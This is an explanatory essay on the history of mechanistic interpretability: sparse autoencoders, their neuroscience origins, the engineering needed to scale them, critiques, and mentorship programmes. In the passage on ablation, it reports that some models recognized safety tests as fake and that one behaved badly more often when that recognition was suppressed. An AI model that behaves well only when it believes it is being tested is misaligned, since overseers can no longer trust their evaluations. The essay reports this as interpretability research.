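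Overlap can be useful when words appear together. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. Clusters appeared when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, and the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. The 2022 paper had found that related features sometimes sit side by side, but it had tested only simple artificial correlations. Prieto and colleagues corrected the toy model by building a better one, which is a good reply to the claim that toy models are a misleading method.

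Results from toy models have also agreed with measurements of large models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave a toy model's features different frequencies, as words have in ordinary language, and varied the number of dimensions. When the network stored all the features with overlap, its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because the square of a typical overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m. Four families of openly available language models followed nearly the same rule. The agreement is impressive because the toy network has no transformer layers and doesn't predict words, but other mechanisms might produce the same simple relation.

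Superposition may not be equally strong in every model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the directions that dozens of language models assign to words and word fragments. In one group, mostly of wider models, nearly all the directions were close to right angles to each other, as superposition requires. In the other, the directions were too similar for the model to be storing extra features at that stage. Nearly all the models in this second group use the same table of weights to read words in and to produce them, but a few don't, and a few in the first group do, so the shared table can't be the full explanation.

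## Neuroscientists and the analysis of artificial neurons

The sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to separate overlapping features, closely follows a method that vision scientists developed in the 1990s to explain how the brain represents images.

### Sparse coding in vision science

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to an edge or bar at one angle in one small part of the visual field. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why. They suspected that the brain describes each scene with a few active cells out of a large population, which neuroscientists call sparse coding.

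They tested the idea with a program that learned a set of patterns from small patches of photographs of natural scenes. The program had to rebuild each patch by adding together patterns from the set, each multiplied by some number. Its score got worse if the rebuilt patch was inaccurate or used many patterns at once. The program had no built-in information about edges, but most of the patterns it learned were short edges at particular places and angles, much like the ones that the cells respond to. The result showed that accuracy and sparseness together were enough to produce such features from natural scenes, though it didn't prove that the cortex works this way.

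A sparse autoencoder does the same with a network's activations instead of photographs, and its feature directions correspond to the patterns. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best numbers separately for each patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a small trained network to compute them in one step, which is much faster. Olshausen and Field were proposing a theory of what the brain does, while interpretability researchers use the method to read what a network has stored.

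### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic's April 2024 update gives the version its team was using by then. Write a layer's activations for one input as x, a list of n numbers. An encoder turns them into m feature activations, where m is usually much larger than n:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

The table of weights Wₑ has one row for each feature. The encoder multiplies the activations by that row, adds up the results and adds a constant from bₑ. Because of the ReLU, most features can be completely inactive. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

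x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, adds them all together and adds the constants b_d. Training adjusts both tables and both sets of constants to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖W_d,ᵢ‖

The part before the plus sign is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. If the penalty left out the lengths, the autoencoder could halve every feature activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations. Anthropic's team had earlier prevented this by fixing every length at 1, and considered the new penalty its most important improvement.

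For example, a layer could have three neurons with activations of 3, 4 and 2, and an autoencoder could have four features. To keep the arithmetic short, the constants are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Total before the ReLU | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
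| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

Only features A and B are active. The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to 2 × (0, 0, 1) and gets (3, 4, 2), which equals the original activations. Each neuron takes part in at least two of the four features, so no neuron has a single meaning, but a researcher can describe this input as a lot of A and some B.

Perfect accuracy doesn't give the lowest loss. If λ is 0.2, the exact answer has no error and a penalty of 0.2 × 7, so its loss is 1.40. If A falls from 5 to 4.9 and B from 2 to 1.9, the squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.36, so the loss is 1.38. Sparse autoencoders therefore tend to understate how active a feature is. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Anthropic's team listed it among the problems still to fix.

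The choice of λ also determines how many features are active for each input. In one set of tests on a four-layer language model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 82 to 9. But when the model ran on the rebuilt activations, it kept only 84% of its predictive performance, down from 96%. The formula can't show which of these descriptions is right, so researchers have to judge by whether the features are useful.

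### From neuroscience to AI companies

Jack Lindsey finished degrees in mathematics and computer science at Stanford in 2019. He then studied computational neuroscience at Columbia University under Ashok Litwin-Kumar, on a fellowship that ran from 2019 to 2023, according to the Krell Institute. During a 2021 placement at Sandia National Laboratories, he modelled memory for sequences on Loihi, a chip designed to imitate neurons.

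Jack Lindsey modeled neural recordings from animals to work out what their neurons were doing as the animals performed or learned a task. In an interview with his father, the writer Brink Lindsey, he joked that this was "the fake neuroscience" because he never touched a brain or an animal (Lindsey, 2026, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*). He was particularly interested in how the connections between neurons change during learning.

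Lindsey joined Anthropic about two years before that interview, and his name appears on three items in the company's April 2024 update. If his dates are roughly right, he took a few months at most to start contributing. He now leads what Anthropic calls its "Model Psych" team. The team studies how language models represent things like emotions, personas and the fact that someone is testing them, according to *Jack Lindsey*, his profile on the site of MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research.

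Dan Mossing leads the interpretability team at OpenAI. He writes in MATS's *Dan Mossing* that he was a neuroscientist "in a previous life", but gives no dates or employers. One project he has suggested to MATS participants would be familiar to neuroscientists. Participants would push a model's activations in random directions, collect the resulting text, and measure how an unaltered model's activations responded to it.

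Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, came from systems biology, a field close to neuroscience. The Transmitter's page *Trenton Bricken* lists a doctorate in the subject from Harvard and a first degree from Duke in a self-designed subject covering biological and artificial intelligence. His background is consistent with Olah's July 2023 statement that some of the team came from biology. Lindsey, an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, seems to have arrived after Olah made his remark about neuroscience, so his background can't confirm it.

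Others moved to smaller companies. Ching Fang earned a doctorate at the same Columbia centre as Lindsey, did postdoctoral research at Harvard and went to Goodfire. Lee Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders as a remedy for superposition at the start-up Conjecture, then co-founded Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* describes his AI research but mentions no training in neuroscience, so he may not belong in this group. He was still an early user of the method, which people could evidently take up without having worked on brains.

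### Lindsey's experiment

A sparse autoencoder's loss does not require the rest of the network to use the autoencoder's features, so features that make sense to a person could still differ from the quantities the network computes with. Lindsey ran an experiment, described in Anthropic's April 2024 update, to find out whether they differ.

Lindsey trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the third layer of a four-layer language model. For each feature, he took a sample of inputs on which the feature was active and either set its activation to zero or doubled it. He then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured the average increase in its loss, the error in its next-word predictions.

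In the three-neuron example, setting feature A to zero turns (3, 4, 2) into (0, 0, 2), and doubling it gives (6, 8, 2). The two changes move the activations 5 units each, in opposite directions.

Almost any interference makes a model worse, so Lindsey needed a baseline for these increases. He started with random changes of similar size, but warned that they might be too weak a comparison. A model's activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random change is likely to fall mostly in directions where they vary little. An autoencoder learns directions in which the activations vary a lot, so its features would probably look important even if they were arbitrary. He added a stronger control, along with several more structured changes that he matched in size to the removal of a feature.

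Changing the features raised the model's loss significantly more than Lindsey would have expected by chance. Removing a feature did much more damage than doubling it. He called the results preliminary, but thought they supported the view that the features are "levers" that strongly influence what the model does.

His worry about controls was justified. Daniel Lee, at Harvard Medical School, and Stefan Heimersheim, the astronomer who had moved to Apollo Research, ran related tests in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They used about two million words and word fragments and a small language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They measured how much each change to the model's activations altered its predictions. As a tougher control, they used the difference between two artificial sets of activations, generated to vary in the same way as real ones.

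Every group of autoencoder features they tested had more effect than purely random directions. Compared with the tougher control, some features had more effect and others had less, depending on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that allowed fewer active features found more influential ones.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that a change has an unusually large effect if it subtracts some of the existing activation. This could explain why removing a feature did more damage than doubling it in Lindsey's experiment. Heimersheim had overlooked the same effect in an earlier study with Jake Mendel, and he and Lee acknowledge in the new paper that the earlier study's baseline was flawed.

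Lindsey changed features that were active in the passage, whereas Lee and Heimersheim pushed the model towards features that weren't, so their results don't overturn his, but they do make it hard to say how special the features are. There is good evidence that features matter more than arbitrary directions, but much weaker evidence that they are the model's own units of computation.

### Lesions, stimulation and full access

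Neuroscientists have long run lesion and stimulation studies on brains. In a lesion study, they damage or silence some tissue and see what the animal can no longer do. In a stimulation study, they activate the tissue, often with a small electric current. Interpretability researchers use the term "ablation" for removing part of an artificial network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that studies often measure the importance of part of a network by comparing the model's performance with and without it.

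An artificial network is far easier to study than a brain. Lindsey told his father that he left "proper neuroscience" largely because it was too hard. An experimenter can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to get the animal to do the task. With a language model, Lindsey can record every neuron all the time and repeat any task as often as he likes. He can also remove a feature, put it back and run exactly the same input again, which nobody can do with damaged tissue.

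Olah listed similar advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, and argued that researchers should exploit them ruthlessly. Researchers routinely record, for instance, how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, and the connections don't weaken with repeated use. Researchers also know every connection in an artificial network, and its strength, from the start. Neuroscientists have spent years trying to map all the connections in a brain, and even a complete map would leave out how strong each one is.

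Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. According to one summary of *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, this can cut the number of different neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands all its copies, which helps explain how a few people could study a whole layer by hand.

Lindsey's team has since used ablation on Anthropic's commercial models. Before a release, the company tests a model in invented situations that tempt it to do something harmful. In Lindsey's account, some models recognized that these situations were fake. When the team switched off the neurons that represented this recognition, one earlier model behaved badly more often. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to check whether a subject is behaving well only for the experimenter. But the result should be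 interpreted as carefully as the 2024 experiment, since many kinds of damage might make a model behave worse.

### The microprocessor objection

Complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and other early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

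They first lesioned the chip by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game stops without it.

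Other methods went wrong in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. In a brain, this would look like a meaningful tuning curve, but the transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording also reduced the whole chip's activity to six components that could only add to the total, a technique similar to sparse coding. Several components matched real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations, but this did little to explain how the chip processes information.

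Jonas and Kording judged the methods against the explanation that engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and those parts carry out instructions. None of the methods produced anything like it, even with perfect data. They thought they might have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of loading a whole game.

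A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that a chip is the wrong comparison for a neural network. Engineers design a computer in separate layers, so people can write a game without knowing about the transistors, and a single transistor has no reason to correspond to anything in the game. Brains and neural networks learn as a whole. Training adjusts every connection a little according to how well the entire network did, which may tie the parts more closely to things in the outside world. Researchers have found cells in people that respond to a particular celebrity, and features in language models that change the output in predictable ways.

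This is a good reason to expect more from networks than from chips, though the essay presents it as a guess. It also sets a limited standard. A neuroscientist can find parts of a language model that track something and can often use them to steer the model, but can't yet explain its output as fully as an engineer can explain a chip.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* is less hopeful, because some of the same failures have turned up in artificial networks. An experiment can seem to locate a function in one group of neurons even though changes elsewhere would alter the behaviour just as specifically. A simplified description can fit the data a researcher used but fail on new data. Fully explaining a circuit can require a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, since neurons may matter only in combination. Twenty neurons have more than a million possible combinations,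 so an exhaustive search of a large network isn't possible even with unlimited access.

By using toy models, interpretability researchers have partly followed Jonas and Kording's advice to try methods first on artificial systems whose workings are known.

### What carried over from neuroscience

The most useful method taken from neuroscience was probably to record activity during a task, change something and compare the effect with a control. Lindsey described recordings from a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Neurons that represent "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had begun the second line, so it already represented possible endings for that line. Researchers can then change those neurons to test whether the planned ending affects the words leading up to it, much as a neuroscientist would test a signal that appears before an animal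 moves.

Methods for coping with scarce data were less useful. Neuroscientists often have to guess from the timing of activity which brain regions influence each other. Jonas and Kording tried this on the chip and got a mixture of true and false connections. Someone studying an artificial network can look up the connections. Lindsey's doctoral speciality, the rules by which connections change, also had less direct use, because engineers wrote the rule that trains an artificial network. When his father asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand language models, he answered, "I'm not sure it does", but added that the habit of thinking about how large numbers of neurons work together carried over.

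For some purposes, Olah has preferred to compare the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's weights as the program, as he does in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. This comparison encourages researchers to work out the algorithm from the weights, as the circuits team did with curves. Such an account is closer to the kind of explanation that Jonas and Kording wanted, but few large circuits are simple enough to read that way.

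Sparse autoencoders have also become a tool for studying brains. A Harvard group used a version of them to separate the overlapping signals in recordings of biological neurons, which, like artificial ones, tend to respond to several things at once. According to the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group did this before the method became popular for language models, so neuroscientists and interpretability researchers were developing it in parallel.

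## Software engineers and the scaling of sparse autoencoders

In October 2023, Anthropic reported its first readable features from a sparse autoencoder. They came from a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. Testing this would require autoencoders too big for one processor and far more data, so the company looked for software engineers.

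### The research-engineer job

According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, which was online by April 2024, the October results had convinced the team that superposition, the main obstacle to understanding language models, had gone from "an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge".

The engineer would build and maintain the software the whole team used to run experiments and display results. Sample projects included collecting activations at scale, spreading training over many processors and planning how long-running jobs should recover from faults. Another was Garcon, a tool for reading a model's activations from an ordinary coding notebook. The engineer would also design experiments and help work out the algorithms in a model's weights, and Anthropic said it had no boundary between engineering and research.

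Applicants needed significant software experience and had to know Python. Experience with large machine-learning systems, language models or the inner workings of operating systems would help. As for interpretability, they only had to want to learn more about it. The salary was $280,000 to $520,000 a year, plus shares.

Anthropic wanted engineers to apply, so it had a reason to describe the problem as one they could solve. It also had some evidence that they could. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic reported training autoencoders with several million features, on models of various sizes, without trouble. But the team had judged these runs by their loss, and acknowledged that a low loss wasn't the ultimate goal.

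Demand for engineers continued into 2026. Anthropic asked for at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience of AI research in a January version of its job posting for *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. It required no research experience in another version, online by April, and described engineering as a bottleneck. The top salary was now $560,000.

### Splitting an autoencoder across processors

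Strad's *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability* summarises a video discussion in which the team looked back on this work. Their earlier autoencoders had run on a single GPU, but the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features (usually rounded to 34 million) and needed many chips.

Its exact size isn't public, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how many activations each layer of Claude 3 Sonnet produces. For illustration, suppose the number is 4,096, as in the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature then needs 4,096 weights in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder:

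33,554,432 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 275 billion weights

Training takes about four times as much memory as the weights alone, because each step produces a gradient for every weight, a number used to adjust it, and the team's training method, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight.

| Held in memory during training | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | 275 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
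| Gradients | 275 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
| Adam's running averages | 550 billion | 2.2 terabytes |
| Total | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 terabytes |

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would fill about 55 of them.

Adly Templeton wrote the code that split Anthropic's autoencoders across chips. One simple way to do this is to divide the features among the chips. With 64 chips, each would hold 524,288 features and need about 69 gigabytes of memory. Every chip receives the same 4,096 activations, computes how active its own features are, and adds up their contributions to the rebuilt activations. The chips then sum their 64 partial results, which gives the same answer as a single large chip because the decoder only adds up the features' contributions. Each chip shares only 4,096 numbers per input instead of half a million feature activations.

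OpenAI needed similar software for the GPT-4 experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Leo Gao wrote the training code, including the parts that spread the work across chips, and ran most of the experiments on size and design.

### Storing and shuffling activations

Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. In *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, each token (a word or piece of a word) takes 2 bytes as text but about 8,000 bytes as activations from one layer.

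*Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar project on Google's Gemma 2 models, saved the activations anyway. Eight billion tokens took about 110 terabytes for a single point in the larger model, and covering every point studied in two models took about 170 times as much. The team still found this cheaper than running the language model again for each new autoencoder. But training one autoencoder at full speed meant reading more than a gigabyte from disk every second, so the team set up servers that each read one slice of the data and passed it to several training runs.

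The activations also have to be in random order, because neighbouring words in a document tend to produce related activations. An autoencoder trained on one document at a time would keep adjusting to the latest one.

Shuffling is easy when the data fit in a computer's memory. It is harder when there are 100 terabytes of activations and the machine can hold only one. The machine could build the shuffled collection one terabyte at a time, but it would have to read all 100 terabytes each time to find the right rows, making 100 passes through the data.

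Shuffling the data in two passes is much faster. In the first pass, the machine puts each row into one of 100 files at random, so each file ends up with about a terabyte drawn from the whole collection. In the second, it loads the files one by one and shuffles each in memory. The machine reads every row twice, for a total of 200 terabytes instead of 10,000.

Anthropic seems to have made roughly this change. Strad reports that shuffling increasingly slowed the team's experiments until a redesign was worth the time. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2024 engineering post, describes a move from rereading the whole dataset for each piece of output to shuffling in several passes. Jonathan Marcus built the shuffle for the Claude 3 Sonnet work, with help from Tom Conerly.

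The *Llama Scope* team avoided the storage problem by holding activations in a temporary buffer. The language model filled the buffer, and the autoencoder trained on the activations in random order. When half were used up, the model refilled the buffer and the software shuffled it again. This needs much less disk space, but each shuffle mixes only the activations then in the buffer.

As models grew, even collecting their activations became a specialised job. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the start-up's engineers collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken about a year. The engineers modified SGLang, a program for running large models quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs. Ten such groups could finish in six hours. SGLang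 gets some of its speed by joining unrelated texts and cutting up long ones, so the engineers also had to track which text each activation came from.

### Choosing the size of a run

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a team that doubles the features has to halve the steps.

Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Tom Henighan used scaling laws, which Henighan had studied at OpenAI, to find the best balance between the number of features and the number of training steps. They trained many smaller autoencoders and noted the lowest loss at each compute budget. As the budget grew, this loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws. The team could therefore extend the trends to budgets too large for trial and error. In their experiments,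 the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. If the two had grown equally, a budget 100 times larger would have allowed 10 times as many of each.

Larger autoencoders reached a lower loss, but a larger share of their features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Some of these may have represented very rare things, but by this count the largest autoencoder had only about 12 million working features. A month earlier, the team had reported less than 1% dead features in its training runs, so the training method worked less well on Claude 3 Sonnet.

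### Tools for looking through millions of features

Spending one minute on each of 12 million features would take one person about a century of full-time work. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly scaled up the software for displaying features so that researchers could look up any of them. For each feature, the team collected the text that activated it most strongly, along with random examples at weaker levels. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, helped check the labels by rating about 1,000 examples for each of four features, which the researchers had chosen for their simple meanings. The strongest activations all matched the proposed descriptions well, but the weaker ones were less specific.

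Other tools let researchers change a feature and watch the effect. Andy Jones, one of the few authors known to have been engineers, extended the software that recorded and altered activations as the model ran. Lindsey, a neuroscientist, built the interface for turning features up and down. Henighan, a physicist, wrote the first prototype of the program that managed the team's long chains of computing jobs. Because people with other backgrounds did much of the engineering, it is hard to judge from the work how many engineers there were.

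Conerly introduced the practice of regularly repeating a standard set of training runs, so that the team would notice if a code change had accidentally made the results worse. This kind of routine is familiar at most software companies. He and Templeton, the paper's two core contributors, did much of this infrastructure work.

### Nelson Elhage and Emmanuel Ameisen

Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, joined Anthropic's interpretability team in about spring 2021, long before the rush to scale up autoencoders. He had worked at Ksplice, whose product updates Linux without a restart, and at the payments company Stripe, where he helped start a tool that checks Ruby programs. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Elhage (2022) compares circuits research to reverse-engineering a program, as Olah has done, and mentions having some experience of reverse engineering.

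Elhage had to learn how transformers work, and most explanations rely on matrices. On his blog, Made of Bugs, he wrote out a nearly complete transformer as ordinary code, which he said would have helped him when he was starting out. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which has 12,288 numbers in GPT-3. Elhage thinks of it as a data structure that the rest of the program can access in only two ways. A layer can query the list, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, or update it, by adding another list to it.

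A sparse autoencoder's encoder makes one such query for each feature. Elhage's picture also makes superposition easier to understand, because a layer can query the list for a feature even if no single number in it means anything on its own. He still thought programmers needed the mathematics, and wrote that real fluency meant being able to switch between the two views. He has since moved to Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of training its models.

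Emmanuel Ameisen had less to learn, since he was already a machine-learning engineer. TWIML's *Emmanuel Ameisen* lists French graduate degrees in artificial intelligence, computer engineering and management, and a job as a data scientist at the car-sharing company Zipcar. He then led the AI programme at Insight Data Science, directing more than a hundred projects, and worked on fraud detection at Stripe. O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen* adds that at Anthropic he first trained Claude to be better at programming and using tools. By April 2024 he was writing for the interpretability team's updates, and in March 2025 he was lead author of *Circuit Tracing*.

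In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen said he had followed the field's papers for some time before he moved. He thought a newcomer who understood features and dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, already had much of the knowledge needed to contribute. He also disagreed with a host's suggestion that research was worth more than engineering. He said that having an idea was often easier than getting an experiment to run and interpreting it correctly, and that people who could do that quickly had "90% of the value". This may be truer at Anthropic than elsewhere, because people there have plenty of computing power and colleagues with good ideas.

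### Casper's objection and the replies

Some researchers doubted that larger autoencoders were the right goal. On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse-autoencoder paper. When the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared on May 21, he praised its experiments but judged that it had fulfilled only three of them. For instance, the team had found safety-related features but had not shown that it could remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could.

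Casper also scored the paper. For each prediction to which he had given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it fulfilled the prediction and lost p points if it didn't. The total was −0.74. This equals the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected about 3.74 successes and counted 3. That shortfall is small, and his stronger criticism is about the missing tests. He thought Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples instead of comparing its method with others on practical tasks, and he had begun to wonder whether the work served the company's image more than safety.

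Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison between steering a model with features and a method that takes less compute. The other method averages the model's activations over a few examples of a concept, subtracts the average over a few counterexamples, and adds the difference back in while the model runs. They tried it in seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked. It did about as well in two and failed in the other five. This choice of cases strongly favored features, and they acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

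One reader replied to Casper that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models. Independent researchers could run many of the missing comparisons later, but they couldn't run the scaling experiment. This is a good argument for doing the experiment once. Another reader asked whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that it was a proof of concept, and that a proper test would choose a list of changes in advance and compare methods for making them. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an autoencoder needs so much computing before it can be used.

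They also disagreed about publicity. A policy memo had claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem in AI, and Casper thought the way Anthropic presented its results had contributed to such claims. A reader pointed out that Olah and the paper had both openly stated how much remained to be done. Casper accepted this was basically fair, but still thought confident headlines had contributed.

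Another response, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the result but warned about the names given to features. Its author estimated by eye from a graph that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was active strongly enough for the name to be accurate in less than 10% of the cases where it was active.

Some of the remaining problems were scientific, so hiring more engineers would not be enough to solve them. The team had no independent way to tell whether it had found the right features. Automatic ratings are a weak check, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score about as well as those trained on real models. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training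 the model had, and they called this untenable. Superposition was an engineering challenge in that engineers could get much further with it than before, but the advertisement had made the remaining problems sound more settled than they were.

Researchers also found improvements that did not depend on size. In June 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an autoencoder that averages over a whole conversation turn instead of treating each token separately. On one prompt with number puzzles, the ordinary version's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new version's top feature was about wrong answers.

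The case for practical use has developed more slowly. In an undated *Interpretability info sheet*, Anthropic told businesses that its techniques still needed a lot of work before they would be practical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review that Casper co-wrote, concluded that the field had to solve many problems before it could deliver most of its hoped-for benefits. By April 2026, Anthropic was telling job applicants that it used interpretability in safety audits of its most advanced models, with real deadlines. This is much closer to what Casper had asked for, though a job advertisement can't show whether the audits caught anything that simpler methods would have missed.

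## How mentorship programmes selected and placed newcomers

Anthropic advertised for interpretability engineers with years of professional experience, so students, and scientists who had never trained a neural network, needed another way into the field. Many used mentorship programmes, which pay newcomers to do research under an established researcher for a few months.

### How MATS works

MATS, which began in late 2021, is the best documented of these programmes. Its initials first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. By August 2026 it had trained more than 527 researchers, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. They work on many kinds of AI safety research, including interpretability.

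MATS chooses its mentors first. In the winter of 2023–24, prospective mentors filled in a form, and the programme's leaders considered how much each applicant's research might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of the research, and what the applicant would otherwise do with the time. MATS then divided the places it could afford among the mentors, and a new mentor's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth.

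Mentors chose their own scholars and set quite different application tasks. One asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda asked for about ten hours of original research.

By 2026 MATS had centralised the early stages of selection. According to MATS, applicants now submit their background, short answers and the names of two referees. Those who want to do experimental research then take tests of technical skill and "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good problems and experiments. If they pass, they apply to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors and their fellows (formerly called scholars).

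MATS's main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows get a stipend, housing, computing time and a research manager, who checks on the project and helps with problems that don't need the mentor's expertise. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, a funded extension of 6 to 12 months starts about two weeks later. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension are accepted. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

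### The winter 2023–24 cohort

MATS published an unusually full account of its fifth cohort. It admitted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15%, but acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to a third depending on the mentor. Funding also limited the size of the cohort. MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after many alumni said they would have come for less, and the savings made room for about 18 more people.

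About 3% of the scholars had no college education. Another 38% had a bachelor's degree at most or were still in college, 30% had or were taking a master's degree, and 28% had or were taking a doctorate. These figures don't include fields of study, so they don't show how many scholars were physicists or biologists.

Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations, and mechanistic interpretability specifically in 37%. MATS decided this was too much. It planned to give a smaller share of the next cohort to mechanistic interpretability and more to evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), scalable oversight (supervising models that may outperform their supervisors) and control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do). MATS estimated that technical AI safety had about 500 researchers, so a cohort of about 60 was large enough to change the field's make-up. Newcomers'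 chances of entering interpretability therefore depended partly on what MATS thought the field needed.

Halfway through the programme, mentors assessed what 56 of the scholars could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI laboratory's safety team, and 9 could found a research organisation. These forecasts are favourable, but the mentors had mostly picked the scholars themselves, and they were assessing potential, which is a lower standard than actual achievement. At the end of the programme, more than 60% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

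### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, selects people mainly by watching them do research. The cohort that applied in August 2025 went through these stages:

| Stage | Dates | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application task | Due 29 August 2025 | Open to anyone | 12 to 20 hours |
| Online phase | 29 September to 31 October 2025 | About 32 | Three weeks part-time, two full-time |
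| Research phase in Berkeley | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | About 8 | 12 weeks full-time |
| Extension | After the research phase | Optional | 3 to 12 months |

For the application, candidates chose an interpretability problem, tried to make progress on it and wrote up what they had learned. Nanda encouraged them to use AI models for the coding and writing, since they would use those tools as researchers. He said he was looking for clear evidence for and against a hypothesis, and ideally something he didn't already know.

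Candidates spent the first three weeks of the online phase on reading, talks and small projects. In the last two weeks, they worked in pairs on a research sprint, and the results largely decided who went to Berkeley. There, each pair worked towards a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

The research phase ended 30 weeks after the application deadline. Participants spent 17 of those weeks in the programme, 14 of them full-time, and the other 13 waiting for decisions and for the next phase to begin. Someone who took a full year's extension would finish more than a year and a half after applying.

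About three-quarters of the people in the online phase didn't reach the research phase. In the previous cohort, five of those who didn't found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The format continued into 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement on DMANET, a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, again offered about 32 online places.

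### Whether fellowships converted scientists

In August 2025 Nanda listed the backgrounds of the people he had mentored in his four most recent cohorts. They add up to 33:

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning doctoral students and recent graduates | 9 |
| Undergraduates | 7 |
| Former software engineers | 5 |
| Machine-learning master's students | 3 |
| Independent researchers | 3 |
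| Quantitative traders | 2 |
| Machine-learning postdoctoral researcher | 1 |
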